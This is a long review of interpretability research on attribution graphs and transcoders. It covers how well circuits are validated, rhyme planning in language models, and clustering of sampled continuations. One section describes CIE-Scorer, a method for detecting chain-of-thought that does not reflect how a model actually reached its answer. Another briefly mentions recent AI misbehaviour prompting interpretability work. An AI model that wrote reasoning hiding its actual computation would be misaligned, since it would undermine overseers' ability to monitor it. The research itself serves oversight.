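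This is good evidence that the graphs rank interactions roughly correctly. It doesn't show that they get the sizes right, since a ranking leaves out size. It also doesn't test whether one feature raises or lowers another, because influence has no sign and the researchers took absolute values of the effects. Some of the agreement is nearly automatic, because tests of direct edges can hardly fail when attention is fixed.

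*DifFRACT* describes a related test on an image generator with per-layer transcoders. The researchers removed one source at a time from the original model and found about the same level of agreement as Ameisen and colleagues did. The 86 target features came from their case studies, so they may not be typical, but the researchers didn't hand-pick the pairs tested within each graph.

In a third, more demanding test of the local replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to it and to the original model, then compared how the two models' internal states moved in response. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. The error would be 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction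 that nothing would change.

These two numbers fit together. If r is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the true one, and c is their cosine, then

normalized error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With r = 1 and c = 0.8, this comes to 0.4, so the error one layer later is about what we would expect if the replacement model predicted the size of the change correctly but its direction somewhat inaccurately.

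The agreement then gets worse with every layer. The direction drifts gradually, while the size can become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the frozen normalization is the cause. In the original model, a vector that grows is divided by a larger number, which dampens the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number. Per-layer transcoders had similar directional accuracy, and their error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster over several.

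A graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for the next few layers than for distant ones. This is a problem for long chains of features, which are often the most interesting part of a graph. The case studies seem to contradict this, since interventions near the input usually changed the final answer as expected. One likely reason is that the case studies used a much less demanding test. They mostly checked whether a group of features or a logit went up or down, so a prediction could pass even if it was far off in size.

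### What the choice of layers and groups does to the evidence

Ameisen and colleagues describe the validation in their case studies as very coarse. They usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also changed whole groups of features, although a graph in principle predicts how changing any one feature at any layer affects any other feature.

Reporting only the largest effect across several ranges makes a result look stronger than it is. Suppose changing an irrelevant group of features moves the logit by a random amount that exceeds some threshold one time in ten. If we try five independent ranges and keep the largest effect, it will exceed the threshold about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Neighbouring ranges overlap, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but the reported effect will still be too large. Searching is legitimate because a range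 that is too long prevents later features from responding. To account for the inflation, one could fix a rule for choosing the range in advance or run the same search on random groups of features.

Grouping features also weakens the evidence. When suppressing six features lowers the logit, one of them may have caused the entire drop, and the other five may not belong in the group. The test supports the claim that something in the group matters, but it doesn't support each label or edge individually. However, dictionaries split concepts into narrow features, so removing just one may have little effect, and testing features only one at a time could miss a real mechanism.

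The pattern of effects matters more than the size of any one of them, because almost any large disturbance will lower the probability of the right answer. An arbitrary disturbance is much less likely to disrupt the last digit of a sum while preserving its approximate size. The addition tests therefore seem more convincing than a drop in a single logit, even though they use the same negative steering and the same kind of groups.

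### Repeating the method on a known circuit

Researchers can also test the method on a behavior whose mechanism they already roughly know. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years. Dunefsky and colleagues studied this circuit with per-layer transcoders in 2024, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studies it with a cross-layer transcoder.

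Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a dictionary with about 590,000 features, traced the prompt with the year 1711, and took the features with the largest edges to each of the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year over about 100 values and calculated how much each feature promoted every possible end year.

Many of the features were clearly relevant. The one with the largest edge to "18" was most active in text full of dates, just before a later year, which in one example was written in Roman numerals. But it mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a general comparison.

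Some features had no counterpart in the earlier work. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and also responded to the "and" in "pros and cons", so it may represent opposites in general. Another promoted small numbers when the starting year was below 27, which is counterproductive for the task, yet it ranked 14th of 137.

The method partly succeeded. It found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but its results were messier, and Goodfire did not report switching any features off to test their effects. Some of the mess may come from choosing features with a single prompt. Averaging over many starting years might have removed some irrelevant ones. The measure may also contribute, because it adds up everything a feature writes to later layers and ignores how features interact.

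Several other groups have re-implemented the method, and *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports that they reproduced many of the original findings.

### When the top features don't explain the answer

David Udell got a worse result with the earlier, gradient-based method of Marks and colleagues. For five prompts in GPT-2 small, Udell checked which tokens the feature with the largest effect on the prediction promoted. Only two of the five features matched the model's most likely token. For "Copyright (C", the top feature promoted closing brackets, and for "To be or not to be, that is the", it promoted "question". But for "Make America Great", which the model completes with "Again" with 95% probability, the top feature promoted capitalised transition words. Even in the two successful cases, the features further back did not help explain the prediction. Several had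 no clear meaning, and one seemed to respond to casual exclamations.

Udell argues that if the last step of a circuit doesn't explain the answer, the earlier steps can't either. That seems too strict when several features decide the answer together. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that go with Michael. That feature alone doesn't single out "Jordan", but it could in combination with a feature for basketball players. Five prompts are also very few. The complaint about the earlier steps is harder to answer, because a graph doesn't explain much if its intermediate features have no readable meaning, however accurate its edges are.

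Udell thinks cross-layer transcoders do better mainly because they write across layers. The comparison can't establish this, since Ameisen and colleagues also used a much more capable model, different edges and a lot of manual grouping. Other critics, however, worry about transcoders that write across layers.

### Skipped steps and memorised examples

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the shortcuts in its toy model come from how people train these dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated vector has length 3, the square root of nine. If nine separate features each write one of those vectors, their lengths add up to 9. So training can lower the penalty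 by letting an early feature write a later result directly, without activating the features for the steps in between.

A steering test might not reveal that a traced circuit skips a step the original model uses. Suppose the original model computes a result in two steps, but in the graph an early cross-layer feature writes the result directly to layer 10. If the test range includes layer 10, suppressing the feature subtracts the result from that layer directly. The output then changes as the graph predicts, even though the original model doesn't take the shortcut. A better test is to disable the suspected intermediate step in the original model. If the answer changes although the graph has no path through that step, the graph has left out a step the model uses.

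The paper also reports early evidence that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can lead to very different explanations of the same behaviour in real language models. When the true mechanism is unknown, such a disagreement shows that at least one graph is misleading, but not which one.

Per-layer transcoders can also learn a mechanism the model doesn't use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a model that only takes the absolute value of each number in a list. The transcoder normally learned the right solution. But when one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that list. The original model doesn't treat that list differently from any other, but the transcoder did because one active feature is sparser than three.

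The original model and the transcoder both give the right output on the list itself, so only a change to the input reveals the problem. Leaving aside the transcoder's other features, suppose the memorised feature is active when the first three numbers add up to more than 2. If we change the second number from 1 to 0, the original model still outputs 1 in the first and third places. In the transcoder, the memorised feature switches off and all three outputs fall to 0.

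Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the MLP layer does. Adding this requirement removed the memorised feature in the toy model. Olah calls the work very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs these responses. A per-layer transcoder can also stray only so far from the model, because it has to match the model's true state after every layer. A cross-layer feature has more freedom, since it can set its contribution to a later layer long before the model computes that layer.

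### Scores that depend on the test

A single agreed number for how good a circuit is would help. Faithfulness scores come closest, but Ameisen and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues found them highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in how one disables the rest of the model.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the baseline in the formula. Suppose the full model favours the right answer by 3 and the circuit alone favours it by 1.5. If the model favours neither answer with everything disabled, the circuit scores 0.5. If another way of disabling everything makes the model favour the wrong answer by 3, the same circuit scores 4.5 / 6, or 0.75. In practice, the circuit's 1.5 would probably change too. Scores from papers that used different ablations are therefore hard to compare.

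Benchmarks for circuit discovery give every method the same test, but so far they offer limited guidance on feature graphs. For example, the benchmark Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used to test RelP has whole attention heads and MLP layers as its units. Most earlier tests also measure a circuit's performance on a whole task, so Ameisen and colleagues, who explain one prompt at a time, had to devise many of their own. Checking a feature graph against the truth requires a model whose mechanism is already known, and the Boolean and absolute-value models that meet this condition are tiny.

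### Changing priorities at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The groups that developed these methods have become less optimistic about using them to explain a whole model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, and the team announced on 3 December 2026 that it now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

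Besides difficulty, Lindsey's reasons include recent misbehaviour by AI systems that needs investigating, and models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it could measure progress directly.

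Circuit tracing may still help an investigator who wants to know which part of a prompt led a model to act badly. This doesn't require a complete account of the model. A few edges may be enough, as long as someone has tested them on the original model.

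## Extending a circuit to other prompts and later tokens

Even a well-tested circuit describes only one prediction on one prompt. Researchers usually want to know more, such as whether the model names other athletes' sports the same way it names Michael Jordan's, or whether the features that produce one word also affect the rest of the sentence.

### The same answer through different features

The simplest check is whether the same features appear across several prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature shared by all twelve "during" prompts, although this was an easy version of the test because the answer was always the same token. Each feature may represent a different kind of context in which "during" is a likely next token. If so, a circuit could be correct for its own prompt even though its last steps don't apply to another.

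Dictionaries can also make the graphs for similar prompts look different. In feature absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs that the general feature should cover. A feature for US cities, for example, may stay inactive on New York and Los Angeles because each has its own feature. The graph for a prompt about Chicago would then contain the general feature and the graph for New York wouldn't, even if the model processes both cities the same way.

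Supernodes hide this problem, since two diagrams can both have a box labelled "say during" without sharing any features. Pruning, by contrast, makes circuits look more different than they are. In a 2025 case study, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were in all three pruned graphs.

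Moving features from one prompt to another is a more direct test. Birardi and Paulo did this in their swaps between US states, and repeated the experiment with other facts. When they swapped the features for one fictional character with those for another, the model named the new character's author in 77.8% of cases. Swapping products changed the company founder in 41.7% of cases. Swapping random sets of features of the same size succeeded in 0% and 7.6% of cases, respectively. These results show that the features carry over to prompts with new names, but not that they carry over to new wording, because all the prompts about books share one template, as do all those about products.

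### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

Transcoders offer a way to study features without choosing a prompt at all. Part of every edge depends only on the dictionary, and for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) this part is

V(s→t) = (Σ d_s(ℓ)) · e_t

V is the earlier edge formula without the activation a_s and the Jacobian J(ℓ). Researchers call it a virtual weight. Multiplying V by the source's activation gives the part of the edge that stays at one token position.

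The rest of the edge travels through attention heads, so it changes with the attention pattern. In the earlier two-dimensional example, feature P has a virtual weight of 2, and multiplying this by its activation of 3 gives the whole edge of 6. Feature Q has a virtual weight of +1, but its edge on that prompt was −2 because the signal passed through a head that changed its direction. Q therefore suppressed the target, although its virtual weight alone would lead someone to expect the opposite.

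Interference is a more serious problem. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. If feature directions were random in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the cosine between two of them would typically be about 0.016. But among 10 million features, about 7,000 would have a cosine above 0.05 with any given feature by chance, and a hundred real connections of that size would be hard to distinguish from them.

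Ameisen and colleagues saw this when they listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model. A few made sense, such as one from an ultimate frisbee feature, but many others had no clear relation to games.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) argues that better features wouldn't solve this, because the weights between superposed features are themselves in superposition. The paper tests a weight-ranking method on a toy model that Olah and colleagues designed to contain interference. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights and setting the rest to zero brought the loss below that of the full model, so some of the discarded weights had been increasing the loss. Interference can therefore be harmful, since even a meaningless weight can affect the output a little.

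### Weighting by co-activation

One can filter out interference using data on which features are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a similar point about overlapping directions in a dictionary. It measures the interference between two directions as their overlap, times how often both are active, times how strongly. Overlapping directions that are never active together therefore have zero effective interference.

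For virtual weights, Ameisen and colleagues use

TWERA(s→t) = V(s→t) × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, and E is an average over a large amount of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each piece of text weighted by how strongly the target is active there, because weak activations often have mixed meanings.

Here are some invented numbers for three sources of a "say a game name" feature:

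| Source | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess feature | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Unrelated feature, never active with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature active on almost all text | 0.05 | 60 | 3 |

The unrelated feature, which had the largest virtual weight, now correctly disappears. But the very common feature moves to the top despite its tiny connection to the target.

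For the real feature, sorting by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept the frisbee feature, which suggests that the virtual weights contained useful information. But many connections with extremely small virtual weights also got high scores, so the ranking depended heavily on which features occur together. TWERA also leaves out all effects that pass through attention and, like other filters based on co-activation, misses connections through which one feature keeps another inactive.

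Another option is to study only the features that matter for one narrow task. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible problems. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For instance, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features for numbers ending in 5. The circuit traced on 36 + 59 was therefore part of a larger structure.

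Some of that structure also works outside arithmetic. In the Anthropic case study, the "6 + 9" feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of publication for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995.

Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections outside addition hard to understand, but the inputs to Claude 3.5 Haiku's "harmful request" features included features for many specific kinds of harm.

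### Clustering prompts automatically

Another approach keeps circuits tied to prompts but uses an algorithm to group the prompts. Marks and colleagues did this with Pythia-70M, adapting a method by Michaud and colleagues. They took passages from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and kept the places where the model gave the correct next token a probability above about 74% or 90%, depending on the experiment. They left out cases where the last two tokens had appeared together earlier in the passage, since simple copying would otherwise have dominated.

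They then described each remaining case by what happened inside the model and grouped similar cases into clusters. They tried several descriptions, including the activations of SAE features, the estimated effects of those features on the prediction, and the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. They clustered 100,000 cases using the gradients and 8,192 using most of the other descriptions. They then ran their usual single-prompt method on all the cases in a cluster and averaged the effects. This produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had specified in advance.

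The circuits also show that some clusters are less uniform than they looked. In one cluster, the model always predicts "to" before a verb, and the circuit has two separate mechanisms for this. One detects words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and the other detects an object between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". In another cluster, the model continues numbered lists. Some features increase numbers in general, while others respond only to a particular repeated pattern, such as a list that has just reached 3.

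So a circuit for a cluster may combine mechanisms that never work together on any single prompt. The researchers noticed this in these two cases by reading the circuits closely, which nobody can do for thousands of circuits. They call evaluating the clusters an open problem. The filter also restricts the results to tokens that a very small model can easily predict.

### Planning a rhyme

A circuit for one token might also help explain the text that follows. The best-known evidence comes from the Anthropic case study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have written most of the second line before selecting a rhyme, or it could have selected "rabbit" early and written the line to end with that word.

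A trace back from "rabbit" found important features at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later helped produce the word. A second trace, from "like" in the middle of the line, contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. This suggests that the model chose "like" partly to lead up to "rabbit".

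The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break. In a test on 25 random poems, adding a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked the right features or the model doesn't always plan.

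In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen turned this idea into two conditions. There must be an internal representation of a future word or concept that

- causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later (forward planning)
- causes the model to write a context in which it fits (backward planning)

A future word can be readable from a model's activations even if the model isn't planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, it's easy to predict what it will write later, but counting requires no plan. Backward planning also requires the future word to influence the words written before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that may be why it later writes "Austin". But this isn't backward planning, because the model would write "is" in between anyway.

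### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose between "a" and "an". The right choice depends on the next word, "accountant". All five models were good at predicting "a", but only the largest correctly predicted "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest always chose "a".

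The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could compute the next word. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could compute how many dogs were left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the graph for "an" in the largest model, "accountant" features activate features that promote "an". Switching off such features in cases where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where it had failed made "an" much more likely. The effects were much weaker when all other features were held fixed, which rules out the simple explanation that "accountant" features happen to point in a direction that directly promotes "an".

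This partly answers the complaint that one token is too short a target. "An" is a single token, but its graph contains the word that the model is about to write next. A trace from one token can therefore reveal something about later text, if that text already affects the choice of the token.

The same experiment shows that a graph can miss a plan. For words that take "a", such as "therapist", the models had about as many planning features active, but changing them had almost no effect on the article because the models mostly choose "a" by default. A researcher who traced only from "a" might see little influence from the planned word and wrongly conclude that there was no plan. Tracing from the first word of a rhyming line has the same weakness. If the model would have started the line with "His" whatever the rhyme, the active "rabbit" features may have no path to the "His" logit.

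### Where open models choose the rhyme

To study rhyming, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models write a second line for each of 985 first lines. The largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. They traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. The larger models wrote much of the second line without any planning. Near the end of that line, features representing the approaching line ending made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

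One test of forward planning suppressed the sound features at the end of a poem's first line and added those from another poem. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is reasonable evidence of planning, given how often they fail to rhyme even without the intervention.

The words in the middle of the line also changed, but this could be a side effect of the steering. To test this, they removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have succeeded more often with it, but it did about equally well with both. They found some signs of planning over shorter distances, such as a "say night" feature that is active before the model writes "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

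Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the line-break result in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new rhyme word at the line break strongly affected the first word of the new line instead of the rhyme. With one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word came first in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme six words later didn't change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected "around" and still ends with the original rhyme.

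Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these dictionaries and chose features by the words they promote. This method favours features that affect the next token, so it could have missed a plan. Jacopin therefore ran a further test on Gemma 2 2B without a dictionary, taking two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copying the model's entire state at the line break from one to the other. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

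The states at the two line breaks differed, so they contained some information about the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) calls a position compatible with planning if one can read the coming rhyme from it unusually well, but calls it a causally active site only if replacing its state redirects the rhyme. In Jacopin's test, the original last word was still in the text, so the model could look it up later, as the Qwen3 models do. The result therefore fits a model that doesn't use the rhyme until the end of the line.

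Whether a model plans a rhyme in advance depends on more than its size. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is also active at the line break after the first line. Steering at that position changes the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature, but it isn't active at the line break, and steering there doesn't change the rhyme. The Claude result is evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that other models write verse the same way.

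Some goals may never be revealed by a single word. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request. This requires first finding the direction, for example by comparing the model's average activations when it refuses and when it doesn't. They note that few researchers have tried this.

### Tracing through a reasoning text

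A more laborious approach is to trace many tokens of the same text. This is attractive for chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out steps before its answer, because those steps may not reflect how it reached the answer. But a text of several hundred tokens would need several hundred graphs, each larger than the last.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, reduce this to one graph per sentence. Their method, CIE-Scorer, chooses the tokens as follows:

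1. It drops the tokens about which the model was least uncertain, because these probably contribute little to the reasoning.
2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. A token scores highly if this changes the sentence's meaning and the model's later predictions.
3. It keeps the tokens with the best combination of this score and uncertainty. It traces back from the last of them and allows only the selected tokens' positions as sources.

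A neural network then turns each sentence's graph into a vector. A second vector for each sentence comes from the model's ordinary activations while it processes the text. CIE-Scorer links the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each kind of vector, and labels the reasoning unfaithful if the distance between the graphs is above a threshold.

The tests used reasoning texts that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for four sets of questions. People had labelled each text as faithful or not, looking for signs such as steps that merely justify an answer the model had already reached. The table compares CIE-Scorer with BiGGen, in which a language model judges the text, and CRV, an earlier method that traces every token.

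| Questions | CIE-Scorer | BiGGen | CRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0% | 52.9% | out of memory |
| Facts (TruthfulQA) | 78.0% | 61.1% | 68.0% |
| Mathematics (AQuA) | 77.0% | 73.7% | 63.0% |
| Biology (HLE-Bio) | 78.0% | 70.2% | out of memory |

These figures are accuracies. CIE-Scorer's lead over the best other method was smaller on the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, at between 1.4 and 4.2 points. CIE-Scorer traced about two thirds fewer tokens than CRV and needed about half as much memory.

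This is a useful saving, and the graphs may well contain information that the written text lacks. But Shen and colleagues trained the system on labelled examples to give unfaithful texts a large distance, so the distance isn't an independent measurement of the gap between the text and the computation. They tested the system without several of its other parts but not without circuits, so their tests don't show how much the tracing adds. The labels also come from people who read the text and can't see what the model computed. Detectors mostly transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects, in either direction, so some of what they learned seems specific to the subject.

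### What is lost between tokens

Tracing more tokens doesn't by itself explain the whole text. CIE-Scorer links sentences by their order and the similarity of their vectors, and these links don't measure how much one sentence influenced another.

Every attribution graph also treats the tokens the model has already written as if a user had typed them. The graph for "rabbit" can include features at the positions of "His hunger was like a starving", but it doesn't show why the model wrote those words. Finding that the planned rhyme had influenced an earlier word required a separate trace from "like".

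The edges of the two graphs can't be combined by connecting the "like" logit in one to the "like" token in the next, because the model picks a token in between. A small increase in a logit may change nothing, or it may change which word the model picks and therefore everything that follows.

Suppose a model writes "red" with probability 0.6 and "blue" with probability 0.4. It gives answer A with probability 0.9 after "red" and 0.1 after "blue", so it gives answer A 58% of the time overall. Now suppose that switching off one feature makes "red" and "blue" equally likely and has no other effect. The model then gives answer A 50% of the time, so the feature was responsible for 8 percentage points. Yet in a graph for answer A that takes "red" as given, the feature has no effect. Its effect appears only if one also considers the texts in which the model wrote "blue".

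## Comparison with targets drawn from sampled continuations

To include the texts in which the model wrote "blue", a researcher has to change the target of the analysis. The researcher can let the model write many continuations of the same prompt and look for the features behind all of them, rather than choosing one output token.

Cho, Roh and Kim argue for targets drawn from sampled continuations in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They object that a circuit traced from a single chosen answer may not hold for a paraphrase, and that a model may produce similar answers through different computations, of which a single trace can show only one. In their opening example, two continuations have nearly the same meaning but quite different feature attributions, while a third has a different meaning but attributions similar to the second's.

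The example is weaker evidence for the second objection than it looks. An attribution explains the logits of particular tokens, and a paraphrase has different tokens. If a model answers "basketball" once and "the sport is basketball" another time, features that promote "the" matter only for the longer answer, even if the model worked out the sport in the same way. The first objection still holds, because a circuit for "basketball" leaves out some of the features that produce the paraphrase.

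### Averaging over a continuation

Cho and colleagues sample up to 500 different continuations of a prompt, each at most 20 tokens long. For each continuation, they calculate how strongly every transcoder feature in the prompt directly promoted the tokens that the model wrote:

a(j) = (1/T) × Σ h_j × (gradient of ℓ̃(y_t) with respect to h_j), summing over t = 1, …, T

Here T is the number of tokens in the continuation, y_t is its t-th token, ℓ̃(y_t) is that token's demeaned logit, and h_j is the activation of feature j. The same dictionary feature at two prompt positions counts as two entries.

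If the continuation is a single token, T is 1 and the sum has one term:

a(j) = h_j × (gradient of ℓ̃(y₁) with respect to h_j)

The average over sampled continuations reduces to the usual single-token score when there is only one continuation and it is one token long. In an attribution graph, this score is the direct edge from the feature to the logit.

For longer continuations, the average loses information about timing. A feature that adds 3 to the first of three tokens and nothing to the others has the same average as a feature that adds 1 to each.

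The researchers also use a separate embedding model to turn each continuation into a vector that represents its meaning. They then look for clusters that minimise

H + β × (γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_features)

The two D terms measure how far the continuations are from the centres of their clusters, in meaning and in feature attributions. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalises having many clusters. Raising β produces more clusters, and γ sets the weight of meaning relative to feature attributions. The algorithm starts with one cluster, then splits or removes clusters when doing so lowers the total. Continuations with a higher probability per token get more weight.

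For the prompt "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'", Qwen3-8B made up many different singers. With a low β, the method found three clusters that differed in style. One contained solo artists with the song title in bold, another bands with some added detail, and the third solo artists without the bold title. The names varied widely within each cluster. Raising β gave nine clusters, which began to separate more specific kinds of answer. The coarse clusters show that much of the variation in this model's answers was in presentation, which one could easily miss by tracing a single answer, but they wouldn't help someone who wants to know where a wrong name came from.

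The researchers compared their clusters with those from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, applied to meaning alone or to features alone. Their clusters had the lowest combined distance in 94% of settings, which is not very surprising because their algorithm directly minimises that distance (plus the penalty for extra clusters) and K-means doesn't. On Gemma 3 4B, K-means on features alone did better in four of nine settings.

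### How attributions change from token to token

Cho and colleagues also compared attributions at different positions in Qwen3-4B's continuations. This comparison helps in judging single-token traces because it shows how quickly the result for one token stops applying to the tokens after it.

The prompt's direct influence was largest at the first one or two tokens and then declined slowly, to just over half of its peak at position 31. An early token is therefore probably the best choice for someone who can trace only one and wants to see the prompt's effect, although this leaves out a lot of later influence.

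The features responsible changed much faster. The researchers took the 100 prompt features with the strongest attributions at each position and measured how many of them two positions shared. Neighbouring tokens shared many, but once tokens were about ten positions apart (about 13 with a different distance measure), they shared no more than tokens from two unrelated samples for the same prompt. Some overlap remained, since even unrelated samples share features when the prompt is the same. But a circuit for the first token seems to be of little use for identifying which prompt features specifically promote the fifteenth.

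The model's own text also has more influence on the next token as it gets longer. At around position 25, the generated tokens had about as much direct influence as the prompt, and by position 30 they supplied about 55% of the total. The average for a continuation includes only prompt features, so it misses a growing share of the influence in longer texts. A limit of 20 tokens mostly avoids this problem, but reasoning texts with thousands of tokens would still have it.

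Averaging seems to help within that limit. Suppressing the ten features with the highest average attributions lowered the demeaned logits of the continuation by 0.09 on average, and amplifying them raised the logits by 0.23. Features chosen from the first token, the last token or the first five tokens had smaller effects in the same direction.

### Steering towards a cluster

The main test is whether a cluster's features make the model more likely to produce the continuations in that cluster. Cho and colleagues chose the most central continuation in each cluster, took the 5 or 10 features with the strongest attributions, and changed these features at their positions in the prompt. At a strength of +1, they doubled the features that supported the continuation and removed those that opposed it, and at −1 they did the reverse.

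For each cluster, the experiment measured how steering changed the average demeaned logits of ten of its continuations. If the features have the effects the attributions suggest, this score should rise with steering strength. The experiment compared the central continuation with two alternative targets: a random continuation from the same cluster, which stands in for ordinary single-target analysis, and the central continuation of a cluster based on meaning alone.

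The table gives the Spearman correlation between steering strength and the change in the score. Each range covers nine combinations of β and γ.

| Questions and model | Central continuation | Random continuation | Clusters by meaning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-4B | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

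On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several valid answers, the central continuation beat the random one in all nine settings, though its correlations were modest. The advantage disappeared on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. With Qwen3-4B, a random continuation did just as well. With Qwen3-8B, steering hardly worked for any method, and removing the features that supposedly supported a cluster raised that cluster's score by about 4 to 5.

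I find the AmbigQA result less damaging to single-target analysis than it first appears. The central continuation is also a single continuation. The researchers picked it as a typical example from 500 sampled answers, while the other continuation was random, so the test shows the value of choosing the target well. The test also doesn't include a single-token trace, because both methods average over a whole continuation.

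The choice of continuation can go wrong, as it did for one cluster in the paper. The cluster contained answers saying that a production company had funded a television show, but the random continuation was "spinoff of the original Holmes on Homes series", which has nothing to do with funding. Amplifying its features raised the score of other continuations in the cluster by only 0.07, compared with 0.60 for the central continuation's features. However, suppressing the random continuation's features lowered the score more (by 0.33) than suppressing the central one's (by 0.19).

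Another test of the method used reasoning texts from Qwen3-0.6B to measure how one step in a solution affects the possible wordings of a later step. The correlation was 0.64 for the effect of the first step on the second and 0.27 for its effect on the twelfth. For most other pairs of steps it was close to zero, and the overall average was 0.13. Features from the first step may therefore be the most useful place to start when tracing a long solution, at least in a very small model.

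### What the average leaves out

The attributions cover only direct effects on the logits. In the acronym example, the features for "Digital" act partly through "say D–" features. An average over continuations would list both groups without showing that one activates the other. The average also omits the effects that prompt features have by activating features at the positions of generated tokens. Each cluster therefore comes with a list of features but no graph of intermediate steps. Cho and colleagues suggest finding the clusters first, then tracing ordinary circuits for any that look interesting.

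*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that includes some of the indirect influence. The method records how strongly each earlier token directly influenced each generated token, then traces that influence backwards through the generated text. If a word in the prompt affected a reasoning step and that step affected the answer, the method counts the word's indirect influence on the answer. However, the graph's nodes are tokens, so it doesn't show the features inside the model.

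Sampling also takes more compute. With 500 continuations of 20 tokens, each prompt has 10,000 logits to trace back from. In the earlier estimate, the full graph for one token of a 20-token prompt took about 1,760 backward passes. The sampled version therefore needs up to six times as many gradients, even though it skips the intermediate steps. Cho and colleagues reduce the time by processing 128 tokens at once, but they still describe compute as a bottleneck for long texts.

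They also have no reliable way to label the clusters. One cluster can mix what the answer is with how it is formatted and how confident it sounds. *ADAG* might help because its steps for grouping and describing features don't depend on a particular tracing algorithm, but nobody seems to have tried the combination.

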